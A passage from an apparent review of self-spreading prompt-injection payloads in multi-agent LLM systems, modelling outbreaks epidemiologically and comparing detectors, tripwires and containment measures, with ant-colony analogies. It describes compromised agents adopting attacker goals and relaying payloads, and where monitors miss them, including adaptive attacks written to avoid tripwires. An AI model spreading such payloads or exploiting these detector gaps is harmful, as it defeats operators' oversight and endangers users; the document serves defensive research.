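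A single clean-up does not last. In this model, if a defender resets nearly every infected agent at once but leaves 1% of the population infected, and changes nothing else, half the agents are infected again 23 rounds later. *Mind Viruses* similarly warns that a payload can recolonise a network unless the operators reset most infected agents together. In the model, even that is not enough unless the reset also makes the agents harder to infect.

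### Population size and speed

A large population gives little protection. Gu and colleagues solved a continuous version of the equation and found that the time one infected agent needs to infect a given share of the population grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents, N. The number of rounds is roughly 2/(b − 2g) × (ln N + a constant). If transmission always succeeds and nobody recovers, infecting the same share of a billion agents takes about 14 more rounds than for a million. With the illustrative numbers above, the difference is a little over 30 rounds.

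If the payload did not copy itself, an attacker would have to corrupt agents one at a time, and the time needed would grow in proportion to the population size, N. In a population of 256, corrupting one agent per round would reach an eighth of the agents in 32 rounds, while the self-copying picture reached almost all of them in that time.

The million-agent run started from 1,024 agents and took 27 to 31 rounds. By the same formula, starting from a single agent would have added roughly 14 rounds, even under ideal transmission.

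This kind of exponential growth depends on random mixing, which keeps bringing infected agents into contact with new partners. In the larger simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, assistants encountered the payload only in documents their users exchanged. Infections there grew roughly linearly, by about one agent every two time steps, which gives a defender much more time to respond.

### Counting infections per agent

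A simpler calculation works without the pairing. The reproduction number R is the average number of agents that one infected agent infects while nearly everyone else is still healthy. It can be written as

R = s × c × d

where s is the chance of success per contact, c is the number of contacts per round and d is the number of rounds before someone isolates the agent. An outbreak can take off if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. The pairwise model fits this pattern. An infected agent there has on average half an infectious contact per round and stays infected for 1/g, or 20 rounds, so R = 0.55 × 0.5 × 20 = 5.5.

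To keep R below 1, the defender has to isolate an infected agent within 1/(s × c) rounds. Suppose each agent contacts two others per round (c = 2). If s is 0.55, the limit is about 0.9 rounds, so isolation has to happen before the infected agent finishes its second contact. If s is 0.17, the rate in *Mind Viruses* for payloads that agents had left in an ordinary file, the limit is about 2.9 rounds. Getting payloads out of identity files could roughly triple the time a defender has, if the payload's location is what causes the measured difference.

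*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of AI trading agents, uses a similar model in which each infected agent contacts k others and infects each with probability p. Early spread depends only on the product of k and p, so halving the number of contacts slows it as much as halving the success rate. On a forum where 100 agents all read every post, each agent has contact with the 99 others, so a payload could sustain itself by succeeding about once in 99 readings. Payloads spread little on Moltbook, which suggests that the success rate per reading was extremely low there, or that most agents never read most posts.

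R is an average, and a single outbreak can go differently. If each infected agent contacts two others and infects each with probability 0.55, R is 1.1, but an outbreak that starts from one agent dies out by chance about two times in three. One or two failed outbreaks in a test are therefore weak evidence that a system is safe.

Small outbreaks still happen below the threshold. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for their expected size. For identical agents, it is 1/(1 − R), counting the first agent. That is two agents at R = 0.5 but ten at R = 0.9, so a defender has good reason to aim for an R well below 1.

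Estimates of R for real agents are still rough. *AgentWorm* projects 4.2 for the most compliant model it tested and 2.0 for the most cautious, but both figures assume five contacts per cycle in a uniform network. *Share-Borne AI Virus* traced who infected whom in its simulated outbreaks and found that agents infected early went on to infect 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. This is better evidence, though the researchers still designed the contact pattern. Wu and colleagues measured how often an agent continues a harmful task it has taken over from another. They warn against inferring R from this rate, because it doesn't account for how often agents make contact or how long they stay infected.

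### When detection misses some agents

The calculation so far assumes that the defender isolates every infected agent after the same delay, but real detectors miss some. If a detector catches some infected agents before they contact anyone, and the rest carry on as before, the share it catches has to exceed 1 − 1/R for the outbreak to die out. This threshold is 76% and 50% for the two *AgentWorm* projections, and 23% to 52% for the range in *Share-Borne AI Virus*.

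Detection usually takes time, and delay raises the share of compromised agents a defender has to catch. The table assumes two contacts per round and five rounds of activity for an agent that escapes detection. These figures are illustrative too.

| When the defender isolates the agents it catches | Share it must catch if s = 0.55 | Share it must catch if s = 0.17 |
|---|---|---|
| Before their first contact | 82% | 41% |
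| After half a round | 91% | 46% |
| After one round | Even 100% is too few | 51% |
| After two rounds | Even 100% is too few | 69% |

An instant detector that misses one agent in six works better against the more infectious payload than a perfect detector that takes a full round. A fairly poor detector is enough against the less infectious payload, and the defender can take some time to decide.

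### What these models leave out

In both models, every agent has the same number of contacts, but in real groups the number varies. In the larger simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus* (12 runs, each with 30 assistants and up to 60 time steps), 53% of infected agents infected no one, and the 20% that spread it most caused 69% of transmissions. The three largest spreaders were each the most widely read agent in their run.

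Highly connected agents have an outsized effect on an outbreak because they are both easier to reach and better placed to pass a payload on. In a population where 90 agents have two partners each and ten have 20, the average is 3.8 partners. But a payload that travels along a randomly chosen link reaches an agent with 11.5 partners on average, because most links lead to or from the ten well-connected agents. An R calculated from the average of 3.8 would therefore be far too low. A defender who checks agents at random would also waste most checks on agents that would have infected few others or none.

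There is little good evidence that a map of the network can predict an outbreak. *Share-Borne AI Virus* compared nine structural measures with the spread in 36 smaller groups of three to 12 assistants, and none correlated with it more strongly than 0.07 when the four models were pooled. The spread seemed to depend on which documents the payload got into and who read them. Contact with infected documents was the main limit on spread in those groups. A healthy assistant that read an infected document adopted the attacker's goal 69 to 100% of the time, depending on the model, but only 18 to 55% of healthy assistants' readings were of infected documents.

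Both models also leave out stored files, which is a more serious omission. In the models, isolating or curing an agent ends its part in the outbreak. But in one of the larger runs, a single document directly infected 14 agents over 41 time steps. Those agents and the ones they went on to infect accounted for 22 of the run's 30 infections. In other cases, a line of infection stalled for more than 20 time steps and then resumed because its documents were still in circulation. Wiping an assistant's memory does not protect it from the next infected document. In the simple count, d therefore has to cover the lifetime of everything the agent wrote, which may be much longer than the agent stays infected. If a file keeps infecting a few readers, the infected share never settles at zero, however quickly the defender cleans the agents.

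The models also hold the chance of transmission constant, but payloads change as agents copy them. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested a version in which assistants had to reproduce the payload from memory, with no outside service to restore it. Assistants infected by the original document left the payload out of 32% of the documents they then wrote. At the second and third hops, the figure was about 65%. Such an outbreak can start with R above 1 and fade without any defence, so an early estimate would overstate its severity.

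The opposite error is more dangerous. Some of the altered payloads in *Mind Viruses* infected more agents than the original. If b rose from 0.55 to 0.65 in the pairwise example, the removal rate needed to stop the outbreak would rise from 22.5% to 27.5%, and a defence that was barely sufficient before would fail.

### Why similar members are at greater risk

Agents that share a model also share its weaknesses. Biologists have tested the same idea in insect colonies, where a queen that mates with several males produces more genetically varied workers.

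In *Queen promiscuity lowers disease within honeybee colonies* (2007), Thomas Seeley and David Tarpy inseminated some queens with sperm from one male and others with sperm from ten, then infected the colonies with the bacterium that causes American foulbrood, a severe disease of bee larvae. By the end of the summer, the more varied colonies, those with ten fathers, had markedly less disease on average and were stronger.

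In *Genetic diversity and disease resistance in leaf-cutting ant societies* (2004), William Hughes and Jacobus Boomsma found a more limited benefit from diversity. They exposed small groups of workers to a deadly fungus, and the genetically diverse groups resisted it better at a low dose but no better at a high one. The fungus also passed between two ants just as easily whether or not they were closely related, probably because it is a generalist that infects many kinds of insect. In termites, natural differences in inbreeding between colonies did not affect their susceptibility, according to the study mentioned earlier. Diversity seems to help when members differ in their resistance to the particular pathogen and the dose does not overwhelm all of them.

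For AI agents, the argument so far rests mostly on modeling. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* argues that a population built on one model lacks the variation in success rates that would otherwise slow a payload down. The pairwise model gives a rough estimate of the effect. If half the agents run a model that is immune to the payload, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 was in *Mind Viruses*, and all agents still mix at random, early growth in the running example falls from 22.5% to about 9% a round, and the plateau falls from 82% of the population to 32%. The outbreak would die out only if more than 82% of agents were immune.

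The benefit also depends on which agents communicate with each other. Wu and colleagues extend R to mixed populations by calculating, for each pair of model types, how many agents of one type an infected agent of the other would infect. If the vulnerable agents mostly contact each other, perhaps because a department uses a single product, the payload spreads among them almost as if the immune agents weren't there.

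Few studies have directly tested whether mixing models protects a population, and the main test found little protection. Gu and colleagues simulated 256 agents, half running LLaVA-1.5 and half InstructBLIP, and nearly all of both kinds ended up infected. But they had optimised the picture against both models together, which makes it more like the ants' generalist fungus than like a payload that meets an unfamiliar model. *Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites Gu and colleagues for the view that a single shared model makes a system more vulnerable, which is plausible but not shown by the mixed-population test.

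A mixed population, in which agents run different models, might at least make an attack more expensive to prepare. *Share-Borne AI Virus* did not simulate mixed populations, but it did report the cost of running the target model while tailoring the attack to it, which ranged from $1.71 for GPT-OSS-120B to $198.58 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The total for all four models was about $320, which would not deter a serious attacker, although the paper did not test whether one document could carry a working attack on all four. A mixed population also gives the attacker more models to try for a first foothold, and only one of them has to be weak.

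## Finding a compromised agent from its behaviour

An operator has to find a compromised agent before isolating or repairing it. The operator can do this without looking inside the model, by checking the agent's messages to others and its tool use. Most detectors that check messages treat the group as a network and look for agents that stand out. Detectors that check tool use can be much simpler. For example, an operator can add a fake tool that no legitimate task requires and watch for calls to it. Both approaches do well in their designers' own tests, but the network detectors do much worse when other researchers change the attack or the kind of group.

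### Reading the messages

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced the network approach in *G-Safeguard*. After every round of conversation, their system converts what each agent has written so far into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The system then draws a graph of who wrote to whom. Each agent is a point with its own vector, and each link has a vector that summarises the messages sent along it.

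A graph neural network processes this graph in layers, each of which updates an agent's vector by mixing in the vectors of the agents that wrote to it and of the links they used. After two layers, the vector reflects agents two links away as well as immediate neighbours. The last step turns each vector into a probability that the agent is under attack. The system then cuts the outgoing links of the agents it classifies as risky, so they can still receive messages but can't send any. Neighbours provide context for judging a message, which may look odd by itself but be a sensible reply, or look sensible but repeat a claim that every other agent has already refuted.

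The detector learns to recognise attacks from labelled examples. Wang and colleagues staged conversations in which they told certain agents to mislead the rest, so they knew the right label for every agent. They trained the detector on groups of eight agents running GPT-4o-mini, then used it without retraining on groups of up to 80. In a group of 65, the attack success rate (the share of agents whose output is malicious or wrong) after three rounds fell from 51% to 12%.

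Results varied more between models. Tool attacks hide a malicious instruction in what a tool returns. With GPT-4o-mini agents arranged in a chain, G-Safeguard cut the success rate of these attacks from 37% to 3%. With Claude 3.5 Haiku agents, the attacks succeeded 3 to 8 percentage points more often with the defence than without it in all four layouts tested. The lack of Claude conversations in the training data may not explain this, because the detector identified attackers among Claude agents well in a test with poisoned memories.

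### Tracing infection through neighbours

G-Safeguard's training labels mark the agents that the attacker controls directly. Zhou and colleagues designed INFA-Guard to look for infected agents as well, both to stop them from spreading the attack and to help locate its source.

INFA-Guard's network receives three vectors for each agent, representing its latest message, the change since the previous round, and the average of its messages so far. The change is informative because an infected agent starts with a clean answer and then shifts, whereas a source agent is hostile from the start. The network has separate branches for earlier and later rounds. It outputs the probability that each agent is a source and the probability that it is infected.

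If messages are the only route of infection, every infected agent must have at least one compromised neighbour, and a chain of compromised agents must lead back to a source. INFA-Guard uses this rule twice. In training, it adds a penalty for calling an agent infected when nobody around it looks suspicious:

penalty = p × (1 − a)² × (1 − i)²

Here p is the agent's probability of being infected, a is the highest source probability among its neighbours, and i is the highest infection probability among them. Suppose p is 0.8. If a and i are both 0.1, the penalty is about 0.52. If one neighbour is very probably a source, so that a is 0.9, the penalty falls below 0.01.

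INFA-Guard applies the rule again once the network has produced its scores. Suppose the network labels an agent infected but labels none of its neighbours. If the agent is more than two links from any known source and its score is not rising, INFA-Guard clears it as a false positive. Otherwise it assumes the network missed a neighbour and labels the most suspicious one as a source or as infected. It does the same when an apparently healthy agent's infection score starts to climb, which may expose a source before its victim has fully changed.

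The rule holds only if the graph includes every route of infection. If the graph includes only messages, INFA-Guard would either classify Bob's assistant as healthy, although a shared document infected it, or wrongly flag one of its healthy neighbours. Add-ons and shared memory stores create the same problem. An operator could add links for shared documents if the system records which agents read them.

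INFA-Guard replaces an agent with a copy of a healthy-looking member only if the agent is a suspected source of the infection. For an infected agent, another language model rewrites the latest reply to remove anything malicious or misleading and keep the rest. The agent should then recover as clean messages from other agents come to outnumber the bad ones. The rewriting does not change the agent's memory, so a payload in a persistent file could return in the next reply.

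Zhou and colleagues compared the two systems in groups with randomly drawn links. The table gives attack success rates after three rounds.

| Attack and model | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool attack, GPT-4o-mini | 67.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| Poisoned memory, GPT-4o-mini | 38.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% |
| Misleading answers, GPT-4o-mini | 59.3% | 31.7% | 23.3% |
| Tool attack, Qwen3-235B | 14.3% | 7.3% | 3.7% |
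| Poisoned memory, Qwen3-235B | 44.0% | 13.3% | 8.7% |
| Misleading answers, Qwen3-235B | 79.3% | 26.3% | 13.4% |

Results from tool attacks on GPT-4o-mini support looking for infected agents. From the first round to the third, the attack success rate rose from 9.3% to 13.1% under G-Safeguard but fell from 6.2% to 2.1% under INFA-Guard. On Qwen3, AgentSafe, a set of rules about who may send what, did better than either against tool attacks, with a success rate of 0.3%. It barely helped against misleading answers, where the rate was 75.8%.

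The higher rates for misleading answers probably overstate the attacks' effect, because the measure counts every agent that gives a wrong answer. When Wang and colleagues used the same collection of common-sense questions, nearly 30% of GPT-4o-mini agents were wrong at the start, before the attackers' messages could have had much effect. Much of INFA-Guard's remaining 23.3% may therefore be ordinary error. *CatchBench* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity in GAMMAF, a standard benchmark for these detectors, one of whose measures includes wrong answers that no attacker caused.

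INFA-Guard's lead on quiz questions may also come partly from the model that does the rewriting. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o, which is stronger than GPT-4o-mini, and instructed it to give the correct answer as well as remove malicious content. G-Safeguard only cuts links, so it gets no such help. When Zhou and colleagues removed INFA-Guard's parts one at a time, results worsened most without the replacement and correction step.

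### Tests by other researchers

In *BlindGuard*, Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested G-Safeguard on a type of attack missing from its training. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen compromised agent gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 50%. G-Safeguard's AUC was 94 to 96% when they trained and tested it on poisoned memories, but only 60 to 64% when they trained it on misleading prompts and tested it on poisoned memories. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) also found that G-Safeguard was almost perfect on familiar attacks, with an AUC of 96% or more in groups arranged as a chain.

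BlindGuard needs no examples of attacks. Miao and colleagues train it on healthy conversations and create artificial anomalies by adding random noise to some of the agents' vectors. BlindGuard then flags the agents that least resemble the rest of the group. Its AUC on the poisoned memories was 73 to 79%, which is higher than G-Safeguard's on an unfamiliar attack but well below it on a familiar one. Looking for outliers assumes that most agents are healthy. Late in an outbreak, the healthy agents may be the outliers, and a loss of variety in the answers may be a better warning sign.

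The detectors in these tests were given the number of compromised agents, which an operator wouldn't know in advance. Exactly three agents were compromised each time, and the detectors always flagged the three most suspicious. In a group with no compromised agents, a detector that always flags three would flag three healthy ones.

*OpenEvoShield* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100 rounds in which both the attacks and the agents' normal behaviour kept changing. INFA-Guard was trained on only the first 30 rounds. Misleading answers succeeded against it 23% of the time in those rounds and 46% of the time in the next 40. In the last 30 rounds, it detected 3% of attacks from new categories.

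The rise from 23% to 46% is probably overstated. The first figure is the same one Zhou and colleagues published for GPT-4o-mini, whereas Zhang and colleagues ran their agents on a Gemini model. The attacks also became stronger, since their success rate against undefended groups rose from 42% to 65%. The 3% figure does not depend on this comparison and is more worrying. Zhang and colleagues' own detector, which keeps learning while in use, caught 62% of the new attacks and wrongly flagged about 5% of healthy agents. But it learns from the correct labels for each round, so someone still has to establish which agents were compromised.

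Unlike these teams, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) had no rival detector to promote. In *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity*, they adapted G-Safeguard and BlindGuard to a film recommender in which 100 agents represent viewers and 50 to 200 represent films, with a quarter of each compromised. G-Safeguard reduced the spread of planted ideas among the viewer agents in every set-up, but did almost nothing for the film agents in the set-up with the sparsest contacts. BlindGuard gave the film agents little protection except in the densest set-up.

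Hu and colleagues suggest that BlindGuard performed poorly because some film agents have many contacts and others few, whereas every viewer agent has the same number. The number of contacts probably varies in real workplaces too. They had to rebuild parts of both detectors to fit the recommender, so their results are better evidence about the general approach than about the original software.

### Tripwires

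A tripwire can catch a compromised agent without anyone recognising the attack in a text. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) adds three fake tools to an agent's list, with names so malicious that no ordinary task would call for them. It also plants five fake credentials, such as a password and a key, and checks whether they appear in anything the agent passes to a tool. A third layer compares the values an agent gives its real tools with a list of approved ones, so a payment to an unknown account raises an alarm. All three checks happen before the tool runs.

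Rassul and Rashid tested AgentShield on simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, with 512 attacks on each of four models. It raised an alarm in 26 to 37% of attempts. They attribute this low rate mainly to the models refusing to follow most of the attacks. Among attacks that succeeded, AgentShield caught 117 of 129 on GPT-4o-mini and all 125 on GPT-5-mini. The GPT-5-mini count seems to conflict with another comparison in the same paper, in which none of the undefended attacks on that model succeeded. The paper may define success differently in the two places, so the detection rates deserve some caution until that is clear.

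The list of approved values raised more alarms than the traps did. On GPT-4o-mini, the list raised 120 alarms and the fake tools raised 15. On GPT-5-mini, the list raised 127 and the fake tools raised 59. The planted credentials caught nothing in the standard tests, where agents never browsed the files that held them, but they did catch attacks aimed at stealing credentials. The list is a form of access control, and someone has to write it for each workplace and keep it current.

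AgentShield raised no false alarms in 485 ordinary runs, all on GPT-4o-mini. Rassul and Rashid calculate that the true rate is probably below 0.8%. However, the runs were 97 tasks, each repeated five times. If an agent does much the same thing on each repeat, the evidence is closer to that from 97 runs, and the upper limit is closer to 4%, which would matter in a large population. The fake tools should rarely cause false alarms, but an incomplete list easily could, for instance the first time an agent pays a new supplier. Rassul and Rashid compare AgentShield with MELON, which runs the agent a second time with key data hidden and checks whether it behaves differently. MELON has a false alarm rate of about 9% and doubles the computation needed.

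Rassul and Rashid also tested attacks in English, Kurdish, Arabic and a mix of English and Kurdish. On GPT-4o-mini, AgentShield raised an alarm in 45% of the English attempts and 33 to 39% of the others. On each of the other models, the rates differed by at most about six points between languages. These attempts include attacks that the model ignored, so a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that AgentShield missed more.

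Two filters that read incoming text did far worse. One flagged 98% of harmless Kurdish texts and 75% of harmless Arabic ones, and the other caught only about 1% of attacks in any language. G-Safeguard and its successors also take text as input, so they may have similar trouble outside English.

Tripwires can also supply the labelled examples that G-Safeguard and INFA-Guard need. Rassul and Rashid treated every call to a fake tool as a confirmed compromise and used these cases to train a simple classifier on 30 features of tool use, such as whether the agent gathered data before changing something. After training on GPT agents, the classifier detected compromised Llama and DeepSeek agents almost perfectly, with no false positives. But they trained and tested it only on compromises that had set off a tripwire, so it may not detect compromises that AgentShield misses.

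The main weakness of traps in a population of agents is that a payload can spread without touching one. An agent that writes to an approved contact through its usual messaging tool raises no alarm, whatever the message contains. Microsoft's relay message spread in much this way, and some of the Kimi agents in *AgentWorm* passed on a payload while refusing to run its harmful command. AgentShield might catch a theft at the end of such a chain but miss every earlier hop. Rassul and Rashid tested it only on single agents, so they could not measure its effect on spread.

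### What each detector needs

| Detector | What the operator needs | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | All messages between agents, and labelled examples of attacks | Unfamiliar attacks, and agents infected by others |
| INFA-Guard | All messages, and separate labels for source and infected agents | Unfamiliar attacks, and infection through shared files |
| BlindGuard | All messages, and examples of healthy conversation | Payloads that most of the group has already adopted |
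| AgentShield | Control of each agent's tools, and a list of approved values | Harm done with approved tools, including passing on a payload |

A company that runs its own team of agents can meet any of these requirements, though it may have few real attacks to label. On an open platform, each principal sees only their own agent's messages, so only the platform could run a detector that reads all messages. A principal could still put tripwires among their agent's tools without anyone else's cooperation.

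### Attackers who know the detector

Attackers can adapt to a detector once they know how it works. Rassul and Rashid cite a study by Nasr and colleagues in which such attackers got past all 12 defences tested, with a success rate above 90%. *AttriGuard* (2026) warns that testing against a fixed set of attacks can greatly overstate a defence's strength. Its own test gives an attacking program a description of the defence and a record of what the defence blocked, which the program uses to revise its attacks.

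Rassul and Rashid ran a milder version of this test on AgentShield. They wrote 48 attacks for attackers with different amounts of knowledge about it, up to a full description of all three layers, and ran 1,728 trials. All 43 attacks that succeeded on GPT-4o-mini set off an alarm, and no attack succeeded on GPT-5-mini. On the two open models, 7 of 41 successful attacks went undetected because of two gaps in the check on approved values, and both gaps look easy to close. Some attacks warned the agent not to use a particular fake tool, but agents sometimes called the fake tools anyway.

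These results are encouraging, but catching 43 out of 43 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 7%, and the researchers wrote the attacks in advance instead of letting a program refine them against AgentShield's responses.

For detectors that read messages, *OpenEvoShield* comes closest to such a test. Its attacks changed over time, but new variants arrived on a fixed schedule, regardless of what the detector had caught. Attackers might also work together. Miao and colleagues point out that an agent surrounded by colluders can look normal compared with its neighbours, so BlindGuard also compares each agent with the whole group. This should help while the colluders are a minority.

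### Before or after the message leaves

For containment, the timing of an alarm matters as much as its accuracy. In the earlier example, even a perfect detector was too late against the more infectious payload if it took a full round to act. G-Safeguard checks agents at the end of each round, and INFA-Guard needs at least one round of conversation as input. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some other agents are already compromised by the time G-Safeguard identifies an attacker.

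The tests may understate how serious this delay is in practice, because their agents speak in rounds and wait while the detector works. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, tool attacks succeeded in the first round 37.5% of the time with no defence and 9.3% with G-Safeguard, so G-Safeguard evidently cut off many attackers before their messages did much damage. Microsoft's platform had no such pause, so an agent could forward a message straight away.

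A system can instead hold each message until it has passed a check. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph neural network to estimate how a message would change the agent that receives it and then, over several further steps, the rest of the group. A second network, trained on healthy conversations, reconstructs the predicted state. It reconstructs normal states accurately and unusual ones poorly, so a large error marks the message as risky. SAIGuard blocks a risky message that comes from outside the group. If someone has tampered with a message between two healthy agents, it asks the sender to write the message again.

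Shi and colleagues include the group in the estimate because an attack may change each agent only slightly. In a pilot with six agents, a tool attack shifted each agent's state by at most 3% on their measure, but shifted the group's combined state by 52%.

Averaged over four types of attack, the attack success rate was 35% with no defence, 17% with G-Safeguard and 5% with SAIGuard. The difference between the two defences was largest for poisoned memories, where the rate was 40% with G-Safeguard and 3% with SAIGuard. The comparison favours SAIGuard because it can block an attack before an agent is compromised, whereas G-Safeguard acts only afterwards. Several of SAIGuard's developers also worked on BlindGuard, so this is not a fully independent test of the older detectors. Another advantage of SAIGuard's early check is that a false positive holds up one message and leaves the agent in the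 group.

AgentShield also acts early and adds less than 50 milliseconds to each tool call. In the trials with informed attackers, GPT-5-mini agents called the fake tools 52 times although no attack succeeded, so a trap can give warning before any harm is done. Ants similarly detect infected pupae before the fungus can spread. But a trap stops the spread only if the agent triggers it before writing to other agents, and the attacker has some control over that order. An operator could hold an agent's outgoing messages until it finishes its current task without an alarm, but this would slow every conversation and still miss a payload that never triggers a trap.

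## Cutting off and removing compromised agents

Once a detector flags an agent, someone has to stop it before it passes the payload to an average of one other agent. Ant colonies face a similar time limit when a fungus gets into the nest, and biologists have measured how well several of the ants' methods work.

### How ants contain an infection

In *Destructive disinfection of infected brood prevents systemic disease spread in ant colonies*, Pull, Ugelvig and colleagues (2018) exposed pupae of the garden ant *Lasius neglectus* to one of three doses of a fungus, or to a harmless liquid, and left them with workers. Spores enter the body within about two days, and the fungus then grows inside for a while without being contagious. After the host dies, the fungus breaks through the host's skin and releases millions of new spores.

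Workers stripped the cocoons from exposed pupae two to ten days after exposure, sooner and more often at higher doses. Most of these pupae were still alive and had no visible fungus. The researchers removed and incubated pupae to check whether the workers had picked infected ones. Fungus grew on 85% of those the workers had unpacked and on 25% of those they had left alone, so the workers were accurate but missed some infections.

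After taking an infected pupa out of its cocoon, the worker ants bit holes in it, pulled off its limbs and sprayed it with poison about 15 times as often as before. When the researchers imitated these steps with forceps, scissors and synthetic poison, only the full sequence significantly reduced the chance that the pupa became contagious. The cocoon repels the poison, and unbroken skin keeps it away from the fungus inside. With eight workers per pupa, the treatment cut the number of pupae that became contagious by 65% after one day and 95% after five. With three workers per pupa, 70% of pupae still became contagious when the workers had only one day, probably because each ant stores little poison.

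To measure transmission, Pull and colleagues put groups of five ants in small nests with either a pupa that was already releasing spores or one that workers had disinfected. The fungus killed 42% of the ants kept with a spore-releasing pupa and none of those kept with a disinfected one. The benefit to a real colony is somewhat smaller, because a few pupae become contagious despite the treatment.

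Sick adult ants often remove themselves from the nest. For *Queens stay, workers leave* (2018), Giehr and Heinze infected workers and queens of another species, *Temnothorax crassispinus*, with the same fungus. All 158 exposed workers that died had left the nest first, whereas the six queens that died stayed inside. Healthy ants did not keep infected ones out, so the separation depended on the dying workers leaving. Of the 91 untreated older workers that died, only 11 carried the fungus. The infected workers' departure may well explain this low number, but the experiment had no group in which dying workers had to stay, and the researchers regularly removed the corpses.

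Colonies can also reduce contact before any member is sick. Stroeymeyt, Grasse and colleagues (2018), in *Social network plasticity decreases disease transmission in a eusocial insect*, tracked every physical contact in 22 colonies of the black garden ant. In half the colonies, they put spores on a tenth of the workers, choosing only foragers. Over the next day, both the treated and untreated foragers in these colonies spent more time outside and kept farther from the rest of the colony, and nurses moved the brood deeper into the nest. The spores had not yet had time to infect any ants, so the ants were responding to contamination rather than illness. In simulations based on the recorded contacts, these changes made the queen and nurses less likely to receive a dangerous dose and more likely to receive a low dose, which can immunise an ant.

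Ant colonies can also respond to disease by changing their nests. The University of Bristol's *Ants alter their nest networks to prevent epidemics, study finds* describes an experiment in which groups of 180 workers began digging in soil and researchers added 20 more ants a day later, with or without spores. *Architectural immunity* (Leckie, Andon and colleagues, 2025) reports that over the next six days, the exposed groups dug faster, placed their entrances farther apart and built chambers that were less central in the tunnel network. Simulated disease spread less in these nests, and self-isolation by contaminated ants reduced transmission more there than in ordinary nests.

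Not every species isolates members that may be sick. *Immune challenges increase network centrality in a queenless ant* found that ants became more central in their colony's social network after an immune challenge, probably because nestmates groomed them more.

The AI agents most like foragers are those that read web pages and outside email. An operator can give these agents few contacts from the start and, at the first alarm, restrict all of them further without waiting to learn which one is compromised. The benefit might be smaller than for ants, because the ants' changes worked partly by turning high doses into low ones. An agent can adopt a payload after reading it once, although repeated attempts raise the chance, as they did in *AgentWorm*.

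### From slowing an agent to shutting it down

Operators often don't know at first which agent, message or step started a failure, and *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes containment difficult. It therefore makes sense to start with measures that do little harm if their first suspicion is wrong.

The mildest measure is to limit how fast agents can act. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, tested self-spreading payloads on three open-source agent frameworks in which a timer wakes each agent to look for work. How fast the payloads spread depended mainly on the timer, because an infected agent passed the payload on at its next scheduled turn. Waking agents every hour instead of every five minutes would slow the spread about twelvefold, but it would delay their routine work just as much.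 A rate limit also gives defenders more time against a payload that travels in ordinary messages. For the more infectious payload in the earlier example, halving the contacts would double the time available to isolate an infected agent, from about 0.9 rounds to 1.8.

A hop limit discards a message after agents have relayed it a set number of times. If each infected agent infects two others, a limit of three hops caps the average outbreak at 14 infected agents besides the source. If each infects 5.5, as in the earlier pairwise example, the same limit allows about 200. The messaging software has to count the hops and treat a reworded message as a continuation of the old one, because otherwise every paraphrase would reset the count. A low limit would also break up legitimate work that passes through several specialised agents, and it wouldn't stop the source agent from starting again.

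A stronger measure is to block a suspected agent's outgoing messages, as G-Safeguard does. The agent can keep reading and working for its principal, but any work that depends on its output has to stop. Zha and Wang tried the attack on one framework with different permissions switched off. Switching off messaging stopped the payload from spreading but left it in the agent's files, while switching off file writing stopped it from persisting but not from spreading. Preventing both required switching off both permissions, and an agent in that state can do little ordinary work. A ban on messages also has to cover shared documents, since Alice's assistant infected Bob's without sending it anything.

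A muted agent may still delete files or make payments, so the next step is to withdraw its tools and credentials. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested a permanent form of this measure on six agents that analyse financial documents. Software outside the model limited each agent to the tools its role required. No agent managed to use a tool outside its role, but injections from one agent to another succeeded 31% of the time, the same rate as without the limits. Withdrawing tools therefore limits the damage a compromised agent can do more than it limits the spread to other agents, unless messaging is one of the tools withdrawn. Any task that needs those tools stops, but the agent can still read and reason, which may be enough for someone to question it.

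Freezing shared memory affects everyone who uses it, including agents that nobody suspects. If the operator blocks only new entries, agents can still read the existing ones, including any that contain a payload. In the *Share-Borne AI Virus* run in which a single document infected 14 agents, a block on new entries would have left that document in circulation. Blocking reading as well would have stopped the document from spreading, but also stopped most joint work. The operator could instead restore an earlier version of the store, but this discards everything that healthy agents have added since. Jing and colleagues judge that rollback is much harder when agents share memory than for a single agent.

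Shutting an agent down stops its work and loses anything it had not saved. If a copy of another agent replaces it, as in INFA-Guard, the interruption lasts longest when the removed agent was the only one doing its job. An operator should also save the agent's messages and memory before wiping them, because they may be the only record of where the payload came from and which other agents received it.

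### Signed messages

An operator can block an agent's messages only if other agents can tell which messages are really from it. Digital signatures let them do this. Each agent holds a private key, which its software uses to compute a signature from the exact text of each message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed that text and that no one has changed it since.

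In Paul and Nandy's system, each message also carries a record of the agent that wrote it, the task it belongs to, and every agent that contributed to it earlier. Receivers quarantine messages without a valid signature. With signing, the success rate of injections between agents fell from 31% to 2.8%, and signing added only three milliseconds per message. The table gives attack success rates by route.

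| Defence | User input | Tool output | Messages between agents | Manipulation of the coordinating agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings in the prompt only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filtering of text entering or leaving an agent | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring of message patterns | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
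| All four added defences | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

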